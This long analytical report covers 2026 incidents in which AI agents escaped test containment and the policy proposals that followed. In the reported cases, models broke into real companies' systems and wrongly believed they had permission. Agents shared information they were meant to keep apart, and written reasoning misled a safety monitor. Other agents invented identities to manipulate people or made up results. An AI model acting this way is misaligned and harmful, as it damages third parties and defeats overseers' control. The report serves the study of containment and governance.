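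Much later, after breaking into an outside system, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers re-ran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This made the stop less reassuring than it had been in July, when it seemed the most encouraging part of the incident.

The likelihood that the model stops during a longer run depends on whether each stretch of ten actions is an independent chance to stop. If it is, the model has about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions, and will almost certainly stop eventually. If a model that has carried on once is likely to keep doing so, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

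The model's belief about whether its surroundings were real affected its behaviour. It backed off every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. It also seemed to prefer stopping when it had a way to do so. In another re-run, the researchers offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and it always used the command within four steps of its target disappearing.

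Opus 4.7 had failed to get into its intended target when it came across a real company with almost the same name. When the researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Its reasons were that it could reach the company's system from the exercise and that the names matched. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

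Opus 4.7 approached the company's system in about two thirds of re-runs, with or without extra evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. So a model can know that its surroundings are real and still do harm because it is wrong about what it may do there.

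Anthropic has studied the early Opus 4.6 less closely. That model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times. It never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. This incident and the research model's both began after the model lost an honest route to its goal.

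### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had been told they were offline and had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It also noted that the most recent model was the one that stopped, but warned about drawing conclusions from three cases.

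Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, conceding that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs because it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". The explanation had come mainly from the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was a simulation. If that belief had caused the model's behaviour, evidence against it should have changed the behaviour more. The 5.5% figure also undermined the idea that newer models had learned to stop.

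This evidence doesn't prove that Mythos 5 secretly knew the system was real. Its answers contradicted one another, so they can't all have been honest reports of a settled belief, but it may not have had one. A person who wants to finish a job can avoid thinking about an awkward question without ever deciding to lie, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model also mostly stood down when told plainly that the system was real, which counts against complete indifference.

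Tools for examining the model's internal activity didn't settle the question. One of them translates that activity into English. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. But the tool's translations are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, the same difficulty that critics raised about ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

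Written reasoning can still be useful if somebody tests it. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had permission, and its behaviour changed when the researchers changed the evidence about permission, so its stated belief was probably part of the cause. An overseer who only reads the reasoning can't make this check. An automatic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have flagged about 1% of its actions, but it flagged about half once Anthropic removed the reasoning, so the model's explanation misled the monitor and perhaps the model too.

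### Newer models in a simulated copy

Four incidents are too few to show how often such behaviour occurs, so Anthropic built a simulation. An AI "auditor" played the role of the environment and gave each model a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted area. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

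Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models did much better, with Claude Opus 5 doing so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Age doesn't explain everything, though, because Opus 4.7 is older than Mythos 5 and did so in only 22%. The newer models also weren't better in every re-run of the original transcripts. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to its plan, but it almost always went ahead at the point where the research model had turned to outside systems.

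All of these rates call for caution. The auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. Also, every time a model did serious harm in the imitation, it had correctly said that at least some of what it saw was fake. A model that attacks a company it correctly identifies as fake might leave a real one alone, or it might wrongly judge a real one to be fake, as Mythos 5 did. Researchers can't use a simulation to find out which unless the model believes the simulation is real, and the studies of evaluation awareness suggest that this is becoming harder to arrange.

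The same difficulty may have contributed to the original failure. Models do much of their training in simulations, and Anthropic suspects this leads them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. It correctly believed the card was fake, but excusing acts this way is dangerous in a system that can't reliably tell when a card is real.

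Anthropic found no single cause, but it did find that training on tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately helped. These tasks reward a model only for accepting that and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released model averaged 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8.

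### How far to trust the assessment

Anthropic calls the incidents serious, but not a new kind of misalignment. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and there was no sign of other goals or of cooperation between models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But it found that Mythos 5 also tried to cross the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs on simulated programming and data tasks, which suggests that the recklessness isn't confined to cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 never did so.

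Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence. The nearest thing to an exception is that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. This modest difference concerns what the model said about its actions. The records of the actions themselves were intact, which made it possible to reconstruct the incidents months later.

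This is still a company's account of its own product, and other AI models did much of the grading. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the companies' investigations. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four, with wide access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks that the two could extend.

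METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by early December 2026. In October, its staff published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent check on Anthropic's account of the incidents.

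## How well has containment held so far, and how much safety does it add?

Anthropic's four exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, so they are weak evidence about how well a working container holds. The OpenAI break-in that led Anthropic to search its records is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had built and tested a barrier and its models still got through.

### The attack on Hugging Face

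In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They had been working in sandboxes with no direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal service. They were not permitted to communicate with agents working on other tasks. OpenAI (2026) called this setup a "highly isolated environment" when it disclosed the failure on 21 July.

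The attack was larger than it first seemed. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI's fuller statement in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on other online services.

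The break-in did limited direct harm. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and the agents gained nothing, since it didn't improve their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the harm could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

Hugging Face stopped the intruders before it knew whose they were. It announced the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI could have known much sooner, because one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was. They tightened some controls and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon online again.

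OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It withdrew the internal model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to release, and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Michael Dalton, a security engineer there, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber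 defence.

### The rest of the record

Other organisations have had similar failures. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a testing partner that mistakenly gave the model internet access. Google confirmed a case in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini models had hacked three companies. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

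The public record is probably incomplete. No law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Moody also describes OpenAI's agents taking over an old German-language wiki and impersonating its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

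Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. In most runs the agent never tries to leave, so dividing escapes by total runs understates how often containment fails when an agent does try. Suppose a company finds ten escapes in 100 million runs, or one in ten million. If agents tried to leave in only 20 of those runs, the container failed in half the attempts. A company would have to know how many attempts its safeguards stopped and how many escapes it missed.

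### A badly built box, or a sign of things to come?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited the safety of systems like those in nuclear power plants. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's environment wasn't truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this view, OpenAI ran a dangerous test without precautions routine in other industries.

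OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company missed early warnings, and although it monitors its models' reasoning during much of its other work, it wasn't doing so during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring knowing what had happened. But physical disconnection would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, and OpenAI could perhaps have loaded the necessary software beforehand.

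Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried about future models. He asks what people should expect of much more powerful models if companies can't contain one of this ability. This assumes that nobody could have contained the model, but the incident shows only that one container failed. Still, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had good reason to want it to hold. If a wealthy company with expert staff makes such mistakes, an estimate of the risk should include them.

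Khlaaf's remedy also suits tests better than ordinary work, because an agent that answers a company's email needs a connection. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American non-profit, favours stronger containers but told Booth that people should also prepare for a world in which even the best practice isn't good enough.

Blaming the setup can hide a problem with the model. Anthropic initially blamed a misconfiguration for its own incidents and also gave Congress that explanation, but later retreated from it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. There are also dangers in blaming the model. Moody objects to calling agents "rogue" because treating software as a person obscures other important issues, presumably including the responsibility of the people who run it.

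### The arithmetic of a breach

For one system over some period, the chance of a breach is

P(misaligned) × P(attempt, if misaligned) × P(containment fails, if there is an attempt).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, a 20% chance that it then tries to escape, and a 1% chance that the container fails if it does. The risk of escape is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Without the container it would be one in 50. The container therefore cuts the risk by a factor of 100, as long as people don't change their behavior because of it. If they trust it enough to drop other safeguards, and the system becomes many times more likely to attempt an escape, they lose much of the benefit.

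A company may also face many attempts. If containment fails with probability *p* on each one and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Independent attempts | If 0.1% succeed | If 0.001% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

A container that fails once in a thousand escape attempts will probably fail at least once if a thousand agents each try to escape. To keep that risk at 1%, a company needs a container that fails a hundredth as often, or a hundredth as many attempts.

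Reducing attempts may be easier. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models tamper with the systems around them during this type of exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. In the table, a 100-fold drop would reduce 1,000 attempts to ten. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood, so the same precautions may be less effective against an unfamiliar one.

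Adding layers of containment helps only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail 1% of the time, both fail in 0.01% of cases when their failures are independent, but in 1% of cases when a single cause is behind all their failures.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. Suppose each layer still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as an employee switching both off. The shared cause disables both layers in 0.1% of cases, and independent failures bring the total to about 0.11%. This is eleven times the rate for fully independent layers, even though 90% of each layer's failures are independent. Removing the shared cause would help more than adding a third layer with the same weakness, which couldn't bring the total below 0.1%.

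### What real systems do to these numbers

The safeguards in OpenAI's tests were not independent. The company wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous cyber work. The review of risky actions and the monitoring of reasoning weren't running either. That left mostly the sandbox, so an outsider who multiplied the failure rates of all these safeguards would have badly underestimated the chance that containment would fail in this test.

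The attempts weren't independent either. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery made the others more likely to succeed. A thousand attempts like these are more dangerous than a thousand independent attempts with the same starting odds of success.

Dependence between attempts can also make a breach less likely. If there is a 0.1% chance that the container has a flaw a particular model could find, the chance of a breach stays at 0.1% when a thousand copies of that model try the same things. It would rise to 63% if each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through. But if there is a flaw, hundreds of copies may get through together. A failed attempt can also help the overseers if somebody notices it and acts, an opportunity OpenAI had from late May.

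The formula also assumes that a model is either misaligned or not. OpenAI's agents were mostly still trying to solve their assigned tasks, and some read what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join in. A model that refuses 99% of the time may seem well aligned, but it would still make about 10,000 attempts if given a million suitable opportunities.

Attempts are also more likely on hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A company can therefore make attempts less likely by letting agents stop and report that a task looks impossible. An attempt rate measured on easy tasks may not apply to hard ones.

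A failure rate measured with one model may not hold for the next. If a developer had used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to judge the strength of the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's successes would have made that estimate useless within one model generation.

### METR's review and the limits of capability

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support the older rating. The estimate covered its models as of mid-July. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the estimate for METR in October and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

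Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. In the review, METR still calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubts that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

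Limited capability is a good reason to think that people are safe today, but unlike a safeguard, it weakens as developers succeed in making models more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 10% chance that it then attempts something catastrophic, and a 0.1% chance that the attempt would succeed. The risk is one in 100,000. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned and to make the attempt, but would succeed half the time, the risk is one in 200. That is 500 times higher, even though nothing has gone wrong with the model's training or the company's safeguards.

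Repeated low risk ratings are therefore less reassuring than they look. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk. If both reviews were favourable mainly because the models were weak, they don't count as successful tests of the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a broader set of reasons than METR. Like METR, it starts with what the models can't do, and argues that they are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly. It also argues that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, but claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent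 one from pervasive misalignment it has missed.

If Anthropic is right, part of its safety margin could survive as its models improve, because a well-aligned model doesn't become dangerous merely by becoming more capable. METR's position implies that nobody can yet count on that part. They disagree mostly about how much a good result on an alignment test proves. METR has the stronger case for now, since models often recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's own report lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Good scores on the companies' tests may show only that training taught the models to do well on them.

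METR's doubts make it unwise to use a very small number for the first term of the formula, though they don't show that Anthropic's models are misaligned. Safety therefore depends more on containment, just as the models are getting better at defeating it.

### A level that is useful but still safe

Many people who accept that a superintelligence could defeat any container still hope that some weaker systems will be capable enough to do valuable work but not to defeat their containers. MIRI itself acknowledges that boxing can work on relatively weak AGIs.

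The range depends on the job as well as the model. A system that is excellent at chemistry and poor with computers might be useful and easy to contain. An excellent programmer is harder to contain because the skill that makes it useful could also help it escape. Better containers raise the upper end of the range, though models may soon pass the new limit. Suppose a model needs a time horizon of 8 hours to be worth using and could defeat a certain container at 40 hours. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so at that pace models would cross this range in a little over eight months. A stronger container that held until 80 hours would add only 3.6 months. A time horizon is a crude measure of the ability to escape, but the same arithmetic applies to any skill that doubles at a steady rate.

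To use the range, a developer also has to know where a model falls in it. Engineers can set a lift's load limit far below the weight that breaks sample cables, but an AI developer can't safely let increasingly capable models escape to find out where a container fails. It has to estimate that point from tests, which are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model with a 20% chance of beating a test on each run will still fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time.

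For the most capable models, the tests may also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That may well have been correct, but the tests were not hard enough to establish it.

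Anthropic tries to address this with early warning thresholds, which a model should cross before it becomes dangerous, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. This threshold is about research, not escape, but it shows how hard such thresholds are to use, since METR had extensive private data and still couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

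The review also appeared almost four months after the date it covered, which is about how long a time horizon now takes to double. A developer that waits for such a review before deciding what to allow will be deciding about a model that is no longer its best. It could instead leave a wide margin by stopping further increases in systems' access well before the estimated limit. The margin would have to allow for sudden improvements, which Anthropic accepts in its report are possible, and for models that hide what they can do. It would also make the systems less useful, and customers could go to a competitor that left a smaller margin.

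Testing one agent at a time may not be enough. OpenAI says its agents could do much more by pooling their work than any of them could have done alone. A developer might correctly find that a single agent's capabilities are below the safety limit, then run hundreds of copies whose combined capabilities exceed it.

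## What do MIRI, ARC, METR and the companies propose beyond containment?

If developers can't tell how close a model is to defeating its container, a stronger container solves only part of the problem. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from training such a model. ARC is looking for a way to find out what a model knows and why it acts as it does, and METR wants outsiders to investigate why models misbehave. The companies are adding safeguards, and some of their leaders also want the industry to slow down.

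### Why MIRI would stop training

Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. MIRI's paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) bases much of its case for a halt on this difference. Governments could plausibly watch every site big enough for training, but once a dangerous model existed, they would have to watch every site big enough to run it. Deleting the model might not help, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest openly available models would fit on a portable disk. A government that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival.

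MIRI's technical governance team has therefore drafted a treaty-like agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits, which mostly depend on how many arithmetic operations training uses.

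| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can watch it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

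About 30 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, so the ban would apply even to new models trained with far less computation than existing ones. People could keep using the existing models.

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, could do it in 18 days. Inspectors can therefore miss some small clusters, but they need to find sites much smaller than today's largest data centres.

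Limits on computing wouldn't be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in about two years, and at the faster rate in about seven months. So the agreement would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the checks. It would still permit narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

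A council, at first only the US and China, would run the agreement by unanimous decision, and a technical body would track chips and inspect facilities. A member could request an inspection at short notice. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, launch narrow cyber or military attacks. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once there was an established consensus that alignment methods work, supported by years of success on related problems.

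### Could anyone check it?

Chips are easier to track than research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check the research limits, including interviews with scientists, auditors who work full time inside AI companies, and rewards for whistleblowers. One model for the rewards is an American financial regulator's programme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so a secret project would have trouble recruiting good researchers unnoticed.

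Scher also reports that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A cluster of that size is "effectively undetectable". Researchers could therefore make a good deal of progress in secret, though they would eventually need more chips to confirm their results, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

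One of the 28 methods uses AI to search companies' code for forbidden research. Scher notes that inspectors would need to know that this AI was competent and wasn't sabotaging the search. Overseers of a contained system have much the same problem, because they can't be sure that the system's reports are true.

The checks on chips also need tools that don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such proposals depend on tools such as reliable meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, none of which is ready for use in a treaty. MIRI proposes starting with human inspectors who have physical access to the chips. If that failed, countries could switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm it. This would be much easier to verify but would also end the permitted uses that make the agreement affordable.

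Countries outside the agreement could continue their AI projects, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could deter and detect these projects if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible while a few companies make nearly all such chips, but less so as more of them spread around the world.

Even willing members might not stay in an agreement for decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains by cooperating. If computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends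 this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These numbers depend on Gan's inputs and aren't forecasts, but a halt of decades would need much more favourable conditions. MIRI's draft would help by tracking new chips and restricting research into better ones, though it would let factories keep making chips.

The most serious difficulty comes from Barnett's own argument. His plan permits people to run existing models because he judges that none is catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Barnett's test is different, but if some existing models already meet it, an agreement would have to control who runs them, which MIRI hoped to avoid.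 Barnett accepts that nobody may recognise the point of no return until it has passed, so he argues that governments should act early. They could start tracking chips and paying for better monitoring tools now, without committing to a halt.

### The price, and doubts about the premises

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and hurt investors. It would also give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because the people who controlled an aligned one, perhaps fewer than ten, might hold unrivalled power. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting the surveillance to prevent a danger that may be far off.

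The case for a halt, despite its drawbacks, rests on the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that serious concern is common among researchers, but not that it's correct, and most gave a lower figure. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) goes further and describes a halt as the only scenario MIRI had studied that doesn't carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

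Some critics who share much of MIRI's concern expect a few years in which AI can do excellent research but can't yet overpower people. Researchers could use that AI to work on alignment, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But the early systems might not be able to solve the problem, or might be misaligned themselves, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Nobody has good evidence about how long such a period would last, which makes it risky to rely on but also weakens the case for treating a halt as the only acceptable choice.

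Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. The idea has gained some support since they wrote. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

### ARC and the shortage of time

ARC proposes to reduce the uncertainty that makes containment hard to judge. If developers could calculate how often a model would do something disastrous, and recognise when it produced a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, they would know much better which channels were safe to open. This work could also help to end a halt, since MIRI's conditions for ending one include agreement that alignment methods work, which would require evidence.

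ARC's work may come too late. ARC can't yet fully explain even some very small trained models, and Christiano himself thinks ARC is unlikely to achieve its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

AI might also help ARC to work faster. Much of its programme is mathematics, and AI has recently produced mathematical proofs that people can check without trusting the system that wrote them. But ARC hasn't yet stated its central conjecture precisely enough for an AI to prove it. Companies also can't base this year's decisions on a theory that ARC may finish later, so they need other safeguards in the meantime.

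### METR's case for independent investigation

After an escape, a company can fix the weakness its agents used, but the agents still have whatever tendency led them to look for one. METR therefore wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. It prefers that independent researchers lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

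METR's proposal followed its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the times they behaved well, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to one company.

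METR wants investigators to find out whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in training. For example, a model may have been rewarded for similar behaviour, and a better sandbox wouldn't remove that tendency. To test this, investigators could train a version of the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

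For an investigation, METR asks for permission to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, question staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

Companies can refuse all of this. METR has only the access that a company agrees to give, whereas air-accident investigators in many countries have a legal right to examine the wreckage. A company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, or cooperate only when it expects a good one. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review.

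METR's record is a partial answer, because it shows that voluntary access can produce findings that are uncomfortable for the companies. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic in that review, and OpenAI let it investigate the Hugging Face attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites METR's findings as part of how people learned in August that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. But voluntary access can't show what happened at a company that never invited anyone in, and only a legal duty to grant access would fix that.

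### More safeguards, and perhaps a slower pace

The companies' main proposal is defence in depth. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that its cybersecurity tests had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. It has since strengthened its sandboxes and added automatic monitoring that can stop a test and alert a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they start, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such a claim turned out to be false in July, whereas an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

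Anthropic is also trying to remove causes of misalignment from training. In one experiment, its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, this model tried to satisfy a grader by attacking outside systems and giving advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. This suggests that removing opportunities to cheat from training can prevent some misbehaviour that containment would otherwise have to stop.

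In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them, but some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automatic warnings. Extra safeguards add less safety than they seem to if the same hurried people are responsible for several of them.

AI companies are hurrying in large part because of competition, and Anthropic proposes to respond with what it calls "pacing". Within a company, this means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Anthropic says it did this when it paused some tests and training after the incidents, and OpenAI also paused some training. Pacing across the industry would need rules that companies and governments could verify. Anthropic says the world would benefit from such a system, if lawful and effective, "as soon as possible", and some of its senior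 leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination. MIRI reports that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown.

This falls well short of MIRI's halt, since a slower race could still end in superintelligence. It also lets each company wait for the others. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one leading company could pause first. It would stop trying to make its models more capable, move the staff doing that work to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. Irving admits that a conditional pause is difficult too, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding.

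On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

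Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic acknowledges that it wouldn't by itself make the models safe. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from inside OpenAI's test environment. If Barnett is right about deletion, training a dangerous model also makes a later halt harder to verify, even if the company never releases the model.

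### What governments require so far

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. Booth says the requirement covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack fell below both thresholds. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to report the attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

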